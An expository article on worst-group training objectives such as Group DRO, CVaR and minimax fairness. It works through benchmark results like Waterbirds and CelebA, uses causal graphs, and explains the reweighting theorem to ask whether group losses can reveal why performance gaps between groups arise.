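# Worst-group objectives in machine learning and the causes of group disparities

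## Groups, losses and what it means for a gap to have a cause

A worst-group objective is a rule for choosing a machine-learning model. It divides the data into groups and picks the model that performs best on its own worst group, whereas the ordinary rule picks the model that performs best on average. Researchers have proposed it for fairness, when the groups are groups of people, and for reliability, when the groups are kinds of data whose proportions may change once the model is in use. In both uses, the concern is a gap in how well the model works for different groups. Different causes of this gap seem to call for different repairs, so it matters whether a training rule based on the size of each group's errors can also address the causes of those errors.

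### Average loss and group loss

A loss function measures error by giving each prediction a number, which is low when the prediction is close to the correct label and high when it is far off. Average-loss training, technically called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model with the lowest mean loss over all the training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) compare their worst-group method with this standard procedure in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

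A group is a subset of the data defined in advance by a personal attribute such as sex, a source such as a hospital, or a label combined with an attribute. For a model with adjustable parameters θ, the group loss R_g(θ) is the expected loss on examples from group g. The average loss is the sum of the group losses, each weighted by that group's share of the data.

Suppose 95% of the data belongs to group A and 5% to group B, and the loss is the error rate. One model gets 2% of A wrong and 40% of B, so its average loss is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.039. A second model gets 4% of A wrong and 10% of B, for an average of 0.043. Average-loss training selects the first model, which is 96.1% accurate overall despite its 40% error rate on B. One percentage point of error in A counts as much as nineteen in B, so a two-point reduction in A's error outweighs a thirty-point increase in B's. A worst-group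 objective selects the second model because its largest group loss is 10%, compared with 40% for the first.

A disparity is a difference in model performance between groups. Here it is 38 points for the first model and 6 for the second. Medical researchers often call this bias. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, for example, uses the word for any difference in performance for or against a subpopulation.

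Averages over real data can hide large differences between groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched chest X-rays for subgroups and found that a model's accuracy at detecting an enlarged heart was 0.61 in some and 0.92 in others. Part of that difference may only reflect how common the condition was, which ranged from 8% to 61% across subgroups. Prevalence does not explain all of it. In one subgroup, the model correctly identified 98% of the enlarged hearts but fewer than 2% of the normal ones, because it labeled nearly every heart as enlarged.

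### Waterbirds

The most popular small example in the field is Waterbirds, an image task that Sagawa and colleagues built to test Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), the standard algorithm for a worst-group objective. The model must classify the bird in each picture as a waterbird or a landbird. The team cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Bird type and background together define four groups, and *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of training images in each.

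| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A model could do well on the training set from the background alone. The rule "water means waterbird, land means landbird" gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%, but gets every image in the two small groups wrong. In the test set, the team put half of each bird type on each background, so the same rule is right only half the time.

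A trained network does this only partly. With average-loss training, a ResNet50 (a standard image network of the time) scored 97.3% on average on new images from the pasted-bird dataset and 60.0% on its worst group. It scored 100% on the training images in every group, so the training losses did not reveal the problem. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar gap on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the model had to tell blond hair from dark. Accuracy there was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. Blond men made up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

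The link between background and bird type is a spurious correlation, which here means a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold in use. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) notes that in statistics the term means a correlation that is not causal, because it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both sides. Machine-learning researchers, however, mostly judge a correlation by its effect on the model. Very few of the first 65 papers Bell and Wang read used a causal definition. In the rest, a correlation counted as spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not what a human would rely on, or did harm.

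A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. The height of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistician's sense. But it is stable enough that a model that used it to predict one from the other might never fail.

### How to read a causal graph

A causal graph helps show where a correlation comes from. It is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), "directly" is relative to the variables in the graph, so adding a variable between two others may turn one arrow into two. To leave out an arrow is to claim that there is no direct influence. A double-headed arrow stands for a common cause that the graph leaves out. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of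 disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) use double-headed arrows for group membership because they do not treat membership as a direct cause of anyone's features or label. In their graphs, the cause is something unrecorded that varies between the groups.

Interventions give the arrows in a causal graph their meaning. An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, and leaves every other mechanism alone. In the encyclopedia's example of a gas grill, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match is an intervention on the flame. It changes how the meat cooks but not the gas level. On the graph, the intervention deletes the arrows into the flame and keeps the arrow out of it.

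Prediction doesn't require knowing what causes what. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, note that the number of storks in a region may be a good predictor of its birth rate, but bringing in more storks would not raise the birth rate. A more common problem is confounding, where a third variable influences both of the others. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a job-training programme. People with more schooling or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol and also more likely to find work without the programme, so those who enrolled could do better than the rest even if the programme taught them nothing.

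*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) divides the pixels in animal photographs into those that show the animal and those that show the background. The type of animal influences the animal pixels, the type of place influences the background pixels, and an unobserved common cause connects animal and place. In the wild, that cause might be habitat. In Waterbirds, it is the pairing rule, which assigned each bird a background based on its type, at odds of 95 to 5.

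Either way, no arrow runs from the background to the bird, because a gull pasted onto a forest is still a gull. Choosing every background by coin flip would be an intervention that deletes the arrow into the background and so removes its correlation with the bird. The balanced test set is in effect a sample from the distribution that this intervention would produce.

### Features that cause the label, and features the label causes

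Schölkopf and colleagues also pointed out that a model can predict an effect from its cause or a cause from its effect. Researchers call the first causal prediction and the second anticausal. In causal prediction, the features cause the label, as when the text of a product review causes readers to rate it as helpful or not. In anticausal prediction, the label causes the features, as when a person's intention to write a 7 produces an image of a 7. Waterbirds is anticausal because being a gull makes the bird's pixels look gull-like.

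The direction of causation matters because the way a cause produces its effect often stays the same when some causes become more or less common. If the text of a review causes its rating, a new mix of reviews gives no reason to expect the same review to get a different rating. This reasoning fails when the label causes the input, as when a disease leaves a shadow on an X-ray. Suppose the shadow appears in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. Among patients with a shadow, 89% are sick in a clinic where half of all patients have the disease, but only 47% are sick in a clinic where a tenth do, even though the disease affects the body in the same way in both.

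The causal direction between an input and its label can depend on how the data were produced as well as on the subject matter. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) classifies language tasks on that basis. If an annotator reads a text and then labels it, the text is the cause and the label is the effect. Similarly, a disease is a cause of an X-ray, while a radiologist's written opinion is an effect of the X-ray. A dataset might record either the disease or the opinion in a column headed "diagnosis".

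### The cause of the label and the cause of the disparity

The discussion so far concerns the causes of the label. The causes of a disparity are a different question, though the literature often conflates the two. The causal origin of a disparity is the part of data generation, selection, recording or model training that, if changed, would change the disparity. The idea of an intervention is the same as before, but it is now used to explain a difference between group losses. Because group losses belong to a trained model, they also depend on factors that need not be among the causes of the label, such as which examples got into the training set or how long training ran.

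In speech recognition, the two answers are very different. The label is the transcript, and its cause is what the speaker chose to say. Five commercial systems, tested on interviews with 42 white and 73 Black speakers, made about 19 errors per hundred words for the white speakers and 35 for the Black speakers. The gap was equally large on phrases that speakers from both groups had said in identical words, so a difference in what people said cannot be its cause.

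The researchers traced the gap to the systems' acoustic models, the components that interpret sound, and proposed training on more African American speech. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) links such errors to particular features of pronunciation. The identical-phrase test does not by itself prove that insufficient training data caused the gap, because it shows only that the fault lies in how the systems handle sound. But if training on more varied recordings did close the gap, the training data would be a causal origin of the disparity, even though the cause of each transcript would be unchanged.

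Schrouff and colleagues ran an experiment in which they introduced the cause of a disparity themselves. They took images of handwritten digits, covered the top of each with red or blue noise, and made the colour correlate with whether the digit was smaller or larger than 5. A network trained on these images was 94% accurate on new images with the same correlation. On images without the correlation, its accuracy was 72% overall and 38% on the worst group. The team then trained on data that they had balanced to remove the correlation. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84%, and their measure of the difference in error rates between red and blue images fell from 0.54 to 0.02. The digit determined the shape on the page in both runs. The team changed the make-up of the training data, and the disparity changed with it.

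Even on Waterbirds, errors have more than one cause. Three of the species labeled "waterbird" should be labeled as landbirds, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), so a network is penalized for classifying them correctly. The mislabeling is large enough to produce odd results. When the researchers shifted the mix of species in a small group, two methods, including Group DRO, scored higher on the worst group, although the change hurt most other methods. Correcting the labels would change the group losses even if every background stayed the same.

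Some work on the causes of disparities concerns gaps in the labels rather than in model performance. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) examines differences in a recorded outcome between two groups, such as analysts and back-end developers, and treats the factors that widen or narrow the difference as causes. Such a gap can exist when a model predicts equally well for both groups, and a model can predict poorly for one group even when the outcomes do not differ. The paper's warning that a single causal explanation rarely accounts for a disparity in every subpopulation does seem to apply to model performance too.

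In *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, Suk (2026) distinguishes determining whether a disparity exists from understanding why it exists. Group losses are an obvious tool for determining whether one exists. A worst-group objective also uses them in training, which tries to reduce the largest group loss. Does such an objective respond to the cause of a disparity? In Waterbirds, it would have to steer training differently depending on whether a group's loss comes from the pairing of birds with backgrounds or from three species assigned to the wrong class.

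## How worst-group objectives are written and trained

A training procedure can respond only to the information that reaches it, so the formula is the place to start. In symbols, a worst-group objective is

min_θ max_g R_g(θ).

The worst-group objective takes the largest group loss for each model θ, then selects the θ that makes this loss as small as possible. The formula uses no information about a group other than its loss.

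Researchers usually judge the finished model by its accuracy on the worst group. But accuracy jumps when a single prediction changes from wrong to right, and training requires a quantity that changes smoothly. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026), which adds privacy protection to worst-group training, follows the usual practice of minimising a continuous loss instead.

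### Why the worst group is also the worst mixture

The same objective is also useful when the mix of groups may change after training. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) considers patients grouped by which medical tests their doctors ordered. The size of each group in the training data reflects how often doctors ordered that combination of tests, which may change as clinical practice changes. A hospital might therefore want a model that still performs well under the least favourable mix of patients.

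Let q_g be the share of group g in some future population. The shares are never negative and add up to 1. The model's expected loss in that population is the sum of q_g × R_g(θ) over all groups, and the hospital's problem is

min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g R_g(θ).

Minimizing the loss on the worst mixture of groups has the same solution as minimizing the loss on the worst single group. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when all the weight is on that group (or on groups tied for the largest loss). If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.9, an even mixture has a loss of 0.55, a mixture with 10% from the first group and 90% from the second has 0.83, and the second group alone has 0.9.

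The general name for this approach is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the worst expected loss over a chosen set of distributions that might occur in use. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a set containing every distribution within some distance of the training data can include implausible ones, and a model that guards against them will be too pessimistic. Their set contains only mixtures of known groups, so the groups' proportions can change without limit, but the distribution within each group stays the same as in training.

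### One step of Group DRO

The obvious way to train on a maximum is to find the worst group at each step and update the model on that group alone. An earlier algorithm worked this way, and Sagawa's team found it unstable in some settings. Group DRO instead keeps a weight for every group and changes the weights gradually. Sagawa and colleagues give the following steps, which repeat until training ends:

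1. Pick a group at random, with every group equally likely, and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(step size × loss).
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
5. Change the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

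In practice, the team processed a batch of examples at each step. Suppose a batch gives losses of 0.2 for group A and 0.9 for group B, the weights start at 0.5 each, and the step size is 0.5. Group A's weight becomes 0.5 × exp(0.10) = 0.553, and group B's becomes 0.5 × exp(0.45) = 0.784. Dividing each by their sum, 1.337, gives new weights of about 0.41 and 0.59. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would give 0.33 and 0.67, and after ten updates group B would hold 97% of the weight. As B's loss falls and A's rises, the shift slows, and it reverses if A's loss becomes the higher one.

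Only the difference between the losses matters here. Losses of 1.2 and 1.9 would produce the same new weights, because the extra factor of exp(0.5) appears in both products and cancels in step 4.

Step 1 already oversamples small groups heavily. On Waterbirds, it samples the group of 56 waterbirds on land as often as the group of 3,498 landbirds on land, so each image in the smaller group is drawn about 62 times as often as each image in the larger one. The weights then apply on top of this oversampling.

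For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the algorithm's worst-group loss and the lowest achievable one shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Halving the guaranteed gap therefore takes four times as many steps. The guarantee also weakens as the number of groups grows. Neural network losses are not convex, so for most models now in use, the support for Group DRO comes from experiments. The extra computation takes less than 5% of running time.

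A common variation keeps the weights from concentrating on one group. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the group weights and equal weights. The worst-case weights are then proportional to exp(loss/λ). For losses of 0.2 and 0.9, setting λ to 1 gives weights of 0.33 and 0.67, while setting it to 0.1 puts more than 99.9% of the weight on the second group. A very large λ gives a plain average of the group losses.

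### Why large networks gained little at first

Sagawa's 2019 experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a language task in which the model classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" when they needed a contradiction, so a model can predict the label "contradiction" from those words alone. The three labels, with and without one of those words, make six groups. The smallest group, implied sentences that contain one of those words, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

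With standard settings, Group DRO fit nearly every training example in every group, just as average-loss training had. Such a network has almost no training loss, so it is nearly optimal under either objective. The group weights also almost stop changing, because each is multiplied by exp(step size × loss), which is close to 1 when the loss is near 0. The networks still had a generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data, which was small on average but very large for the rare groups. Group DRO does not directly address this gap, because it appears only on new data.

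The team's solution was to strengthen regularisation, which is any measure that keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. One kind adds a penalty for large parameters. The penalty's usual coefficient for a ResNet50 is 0.0001, and the team raised it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Another kind, early stopping, ends training after a few passes through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new data in per cent, first for average-loss training and then for Group DRO.

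| Training setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 → 76.9 | 41.1 → 41.1 | 65.7 → 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 → 84.6 | 37.8 → 86.7 | not reported |
| Early stopping | 6.7 → 86.0 | 25.0 → 88.3 | 66.0 → 77.7 |
| Best setting found for each method | 63.7 → 91.4 | 47.8 → 88.9 | 66.4 → 77.7 |

With standard settings, Group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds, barely improved on MultiNLI, and did not improve on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless describe these results, shown in the first row, as no improvement. The argument about zero loss applies only to the end of training, so the weights may have mattered earlier in training.

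The gains in the middle rows are so large partly because regularisation hurt average-loss training. When a network can no longer fit every example, average-loss training sacrifices accuracy on the small groups. Under the strong penalty, its accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 36% even on the training images, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. The last row is the fairer comparison, and Group DRO still gains 28, 41 and 11 points there, while average accuracy falls by between one and four points. The team chose when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set, so these results also depend on having group labels for that set.

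Even a well-regularised network generalises less well on small groups. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. The team therefore tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. At C = 4 the adjustment was too large, and the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

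Sampling equally from every group, without changing the weights during training, is simpler and did almost as well on the images, with worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, worse than training on average loss, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group. Under some conditions, a suitable set of fixed weights can reproduce the worst-group solution exactly.

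### When nobody knows the groups

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. A company that runs a speech recogniser may not know its users' accents or be allowed to ask about their ethnicity. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method for such cases and gave a reason to think that average-loss training makes disparities worse over time.

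Their argument is about feedback. People whom a system serves badly tend to stop using it, and then they no longer supply data for the next version. In the team's model, the expected number of users from group k in the next round is

(users now) × ν(R_k) + b_k,

where ν(R_k) is the fraction who stay, which falls as the group's loss rises, and b_k is the number of newcomers. Suppose the fraction who leave equals the error rate, and 1,000 people from each of two groups join in every round. A group with a 10% error rate levels off at 10,000 users, because at that size 1,000 leave and 1,000 arrive. A group with a 40% error rate levels off at 2,500. The company then retrains on data in which the first group outnumbers the second by four to one, and average-loss training tilts further towards the first.

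The process can begin even when two groups are equal in size and have the same loss. Suppose one group is at −1 and the other at +1, and a model outputs a single number, with a loss for each user equal to the distance between that number and the user. An output of 0 is fair because it gives both groups the same loss, but every number between −1 and +1 has the same average loss. As soon as the first group is larger by one user, −1 gives the lowest average loss. Hashimoto and colleagues show that no retention function ν makes the fair solution stable in this example. They also simulated a classification task, starting with equal groups and a classifier about equally accurate on both. On most runs with average-loss training, accuracy for whichever group became the minority dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds, while their method kept it at about 80%.

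The method cannot weight groups, so it weights individual examples. Let w be an example's probability under a new distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. The chi-square divergence of the new distribution from the training distribution is the average of (w − 1)² over the training data. The method minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions whose divergence is at most r, where r = (1/α_min − 1)² and α_min is a lower bound on the smallest group's share of the data.

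With α_min = 0.2, the divergence limit r is 16. Suppose a group makes up a fifth of the training data. Reweighting the data to represent only that group raises each member's weight to 5 and lowers everyone else's to 0. If the groups do not overlap, the divergence is 0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × 1² = 4, which is below the limit. The worst-case loss is therefore an upper bound on the loss of any group of that size or larger, whoever its members are, and reducing the worst-case loss lowers that bound.

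Training is fairly simple. It ignores examples with a loss below some threshold η and minimises the average squared excess over η for the rest. If η is 0.5, losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5 contribute 0, 0.04 and 1, so the third counts 25 times as much as the second.

The team tested this on an autocomplete system trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. Crowd workers typed tweets in one of the two dialects with the system's help, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. The team used the 1,000 responses to simulate what would happen over many rounds. For the minority dialect, the robust objective raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight drop for the majority. The experiment supports the claim that the method serves the minority dialect better, but it is weaker evidence for the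 feedback loop, because the workers copied assigned tweets and the team didn't observe anyone leaving.

Hashimoto and colleagues wrote that "fairness is fundamentally a causal question" and that methods based on observation can control only limited aspects of it. They considered their own method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions.

### The average of the worst share

A related objective is to minimise the average loss over the α share of examples with the highest losses. This average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Alpha and Prejudice* why this objective protects groups that nobody has labeled. If a group makes up at least a share α of the data, its average loss cannot exceed the CVaR.

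Suppose there are ten people and α is 0.2. Group B has two members, with losses of 0.9 and 0.3. Group A has eight, one with a loss of 0.8 and seven with 0.1. Group B has the higher mean loss, 0.6. The worst fifth are the people with losses of 0.9 and 0.8, so the CVaR is 0.85. The chi-square limit of 16 allows all the weight to go on the single worst example, so that objective equals 0.9. Li and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss is always at most the CVaR, which is always at most the chi-square value. CVaR is therefore the tighter upper bound on the worst group's loss. But minimizing it in this example means training on one person from each group and leaving out half of group B.

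Both objectives need an estimate of α, which Li and colleagues suggest getting by randomised response, an old survey technique. Each participant flips a coin and gives their true sex if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "female" for heads and "male" for tails. If 35% say "female", the true female share is about 2 × 0.35 − 0.5 = 20%, and no single answer reveals anyone's sex with certainty.

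When α is small, CVaR uses very few examples at each training step, and Li and colleagues found that this produced poorer models. They also argue that a large loss does not reliably indicate which examples will help, because an example can have a large loss and still give the model no direction in which to improve. Their method gives more weight to examples whose gradients (the directions of parameter change that affect their losses) align with the gradient for the worst share.

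In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic worry: the "least advantaged group" in a classification task may consist mainly of misclassified examples, so a model that concentrates on it may become sensitive to outliers without helping a disadvantaged community. Hashimoto and colleagues had raised the same problem, which arises because a high-loss cluster of corrupted data can look just like a minority group.

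All these methods are closely related mathematically. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, proved that CVaR and Group DRO are special cases of a single robust optimisation problem. In practice, the methods differ in whether someone has to define the groups.

### Minimax fairness and equal losses

When the groups are groups of people, the worst-group objective is called minimax group fairness. Hashimoto and colleagues connect it with the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which judges a social arrangement by how well its worst-off members do. Equal error rates across groups are a more familiar criterion in fairness research.

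The minimax and equal-error criteria can disagree. Suppose one model gets 4% of group A and 10% of group B wrong, while another gets 10% of each wrong. Only the second has equal error rates, but it is worse for group A and no better for group B. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) shows that in a minimax solution, no group's error is higher than the common error rate of any equal-error model from the same class. If an equal-error model has a common error rate e, its largest group error is also e. A minimax model has the smallest possible largest group error, so none of its group errors exceeds e.

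This result suggests that equality is a strange goal when error is the only concern. Requiring equal errors is meant to reduce the worse-off group's errors, but a model can also comply by making more mistakes on the other group. The theorem does not address other reasons for wanting equal errors, such as a belief that unequal ones express disrespect or a regulator's requirement.

Minimax fairness compares models only by their largest group error, so it ranks the two models above equally, since both have a maximum of 10%. With three groups, errors of 10%, 9% and 9% count as no worse than errors of 10%, 3% and 2%. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) proposes breaking ties by choosing, among the models with the smallest maximum error, those with the smallest second-highest error, then the smallest third-highest, and so on.

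Lowering the largest error limits inequality between groups. Li and colleagues note that if accuracy on the worst group is 90%, no two groups can differ by more than 10 points, because no group can score above 100%.

Papers sometimes blur the distinction between helping the worst-off group and making groups equal. Wang, Yin and colleagues describe Rawlsian fairness as improving the position of the least advantaged, but their formula instead seeks equality by minimising the variance of average benefit across groups. A model that gets 10% of both groups wrong has zero variance, so it scores better under the formula than one with errors of 4% and 10%.

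### Uncertainty inside small groups

Group DRO lets the proportions of the groups change but assumes that the training examples in each group represent it well. That is a strong assumption for a group as small as the 56 waterbirds on land. Two recent methods allow a group's examples to differ between training and deployment.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* adds a step to each round of Group DRO. Before computing the loss, the algorithm shifts the network's internal representation of the example slightly in the direction that increases the loss. The maximum shift is ε/√n_g, where ε is a tuned constant, so it is about eight times as large for the smallest Waterbirds group as for the largest. Sagawa's adjustment for group size also uses 1/√n_g, but it adds a constant to the group's loss instead of making the examples harder.

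The extra step made little difference on the standard datasets. Worst-group accuracy was 90.8% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, compared with 90.6% and 89.3% for Group DRO. The researchers then changed the rare group between training and testing. In CelebA, the blond men in the training set had no glasses, while those in the test set all wore them. Accuracy fell to 59.8% for Group DRO and 72.1% for the new method, which was clearly better but still about 18 points below its standard CelebA result.

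*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) surrounds each group with a set of nearby distributions. It measures nearness by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the points of one dataset would have to move to turn it into another. Training has three levels. The innermost finds the worst nearby version of each group, the next finds the worst mixture of those versions, and the outermost chooses the model. In practice, the algorithm moves each training example to increase its loss and subtracts a penalty for the distance moved.

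They tested the method on census records of 47,621 people, predicting whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. Race and income together defined six groups, the smallest of which had 501 people. The training data contained equal numbers of people at each level of education, while the test data kept the natural distribution. Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy averaged 8% for average-loss training, 56% for Group DRO and 61% for the new method. The standard deviations were 4 points for Group DRO and 6 for the new method, so the 5-point difference is at most weak evidence that the new method is better.

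Konti's team saw a larger advantage for the new method when they varied the mix of education levels in the test data. Its worst-group accuracy was 60 to 63%, compared with around 40 to 45% for Group DRO. This probably overstates the advantage somewhat, because they reported the new method at its best-performing penalty, a setting that Group DRO does not have.

The census experiment also included a method that ignores groups and guards against distributions near the training data as a whole. Its worst-group accuracy was 3%, lower than that of average-loss training. Konti and colleagues attribute this to the large groups, which still dominate the objective when it uses a single set of distributions around the pooled data.

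### Worst-group training in language models

Language models are trained on many kinds of data, which can be grouped in many ways. *RobustDebias* (2026) applies DRO when fine-tuning language models to reduce social bias, and it groups sentences by the demographic terms in them. Sentences with gendered language belong to the gender group, and those with religious terms belong to the religion group. Because these are groups of sentences, a low worst-group loss does not necessarily mean that the model works well for the people the sentences mention. Worst-group objectives are also used in preference training, where a model learns from people's choices between alternative answers. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes Group Robust Preference Optimization, which gives more weight to groups whose preferences the model has fitted badly and adjusts for group size so that small groups are not disadvantaged.

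Group DRO, the standard algorithm, does not always help. *STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters to classify what patients and clinicians were doing in messages to each other, such as giving information or sharing a decision. The training set had 448 messages and nine main categories, two of which accounted for more than 65% of the labels. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, Group DRO lowered the F1 scores of the three smaller models by an average of 1.9 points on the main categories and 1.6 on the subcategories. F1 combines the share of true labels a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

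Fodeh and colleagues attribute the trouble to how Group DRO updates its weights. A batch may contain only one or two examples of a rare category, so the category's measured loss jumps around, and Group DRO adjusts the weights after each jump. Because the weights must add up to 1, raising one also lowers the others, including those of categories that were doing fine. Their version tracks a running average of each category's loss, gives extra weight only to categories that stay hard, and never reduces the rest below their normal weight. It scored 1.1 points above ordinary fine-tuning on average and 2.2 above standard Group DRO. These gains are small, but they suggest that the weight updates caused part of the trouble.

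Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) move furthest from the original idea in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They use reinforcement learning to train models to solve mathematical problems. The model attempts each problem several times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Their groups are bins of problems with similar recent success rates, so a problem changes groups as the model improves. One version of the method gives more weight to bins with high loss. Another gives more attempts to bins where extra attempts are most informative, while keeping the average number of attempts fixed.

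They tested both on Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and counted a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts was right. The first version raised this measure by 9 to 13% relative to the baseline, and the second by 9 to 11%. These gains are in overall accuracy on mathematical benchmarks, so the worst-group objective serves mainly to choose which problems the model trains on. The bins reflect only how often the model fails on a problem, so a problem with a wrong answer in the key can land in the same bin as one that is merely very hard.

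## Why group losses alone cannot show the cause of a gap

A short theorem shows that a worst-group objective can change a model only by changing how much each group counts. If it had other ways to do so, it might respond differently to two causes that produce the same loss.

### The reweighting theorem

A developer could replace the groups' actual shares of the data with other shares, λ_g for group g, and train on the average loss over that mixture. Słowik and Bottou (2022) proved in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* that every worst-group solution corresponds to some mixture of this kind.

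Their theorem assumes a finite number of groups whose losses vary smoothly with the parameters. Let θ* be a local solution of the worst-group problem, meaning that no nearby θ has a smaller largest group loss. Then there are shares λ_g, none of them negative and adding up to 1, for which

Σ_g λ_g ∇R_g(θ*) = 0.

Here ∇R_g is the gradient of group g's loss, the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest. The equation makes θ* a stationary point of the mixture's average loss, which is a place where the loss is momentarily flat, like the bottom of a valley or the top of a hill. The proof has five steps:

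1. Take the gradients of all the group losses at θ* and form every weighted average of them. These averages fill a region, such as a line segment for two groups or a triangle for three.
2. If the region contains the zero vector, some set of weights makes the weighted average zero, and the theorem holds.
3. Suppose that it does not, and let u be the point of the region nearest to zero. Every gradient g then satisfies u·g ≥ ‖u‖², which is positive. Otherwise a small move from u towards g would stay inside the region and come closer to zero.
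4. Change the parameters by −tu, where t is small and positive. Each group's loss falls by about t(u·g), which is at least t‖u‖².
5. If every loss falls, so does the largest one. But θ* was a local solution, so this is impossible, and the region must contain zero after all.

With a single parameter, the gradients are slopes. If every group's loss sloped upwards at θ*, lowering θ would reduce them all, so at a solution some slope must be zero or two slopes must have opposite signs. For example, slopes of 3 and −1 cancel with weights of 1/4 and 3/4. Groups whose loss is below the maximum need no weight, because a small enough step keeps it there.

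Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues had already stated the result in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), but with an extra technical condition that the newer proof removes. Słowik and Bottou also extended the result to infinite sets of distributions, provided that the distributions do not spread out without limit.

The theorem still holds if the objective subtracts a fixed number r_g from each group's loss before taking the maximum, because subtracting a constant does not change the gradient. Sagawa's adjustment for group size is such a constant. Conversely, if θ* is a local minimum of the average loss on some mixture, it is a local solution of the worst-group problem with r_g = R_g(θ*). Otherwise, some nearby θ would lower every group's loss, and therefore the mixture's loss. Choosing the constants and choosing the mixture weights are therefore closely related ways to decide how much worse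 one group may do than another.

### When the flat point is a hilltop

For convex losses, every stationary point is a minimum, so ordinary training on the right mixture of groups can reach the worst-group solution. For nonconvex losses, it may not. Słowik and Bottou give an example with one parameter w and two losses, tanh(1 + w) + εw² and tanh(1 − w) + εw², where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and ε is a tiny positive number. At w = 0 both losses are about 0.76, and any small move raises one of them, so 0 is the worst-group solution. But 0 is a local maximum of the even mixture, so training on that mixture would move toward an unequal result such as w = −1, where the losses are about 0 and 0.96 and their average is 0.48.

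Słowik and Bottou expect the problem to be rare in large networks, where the loss tends to be flat in most directions and curve upwards in a few, but they say this needs more evidence. Large networks also raise a different difficulty, because if a network fits every training example, all the gradients are close to zero and any set of weights satisfies the equation. The theorem then does not show which of the many fitted models training will produce, which is consistent with Sagawa's finding that Group DRO needed strong regularisation.

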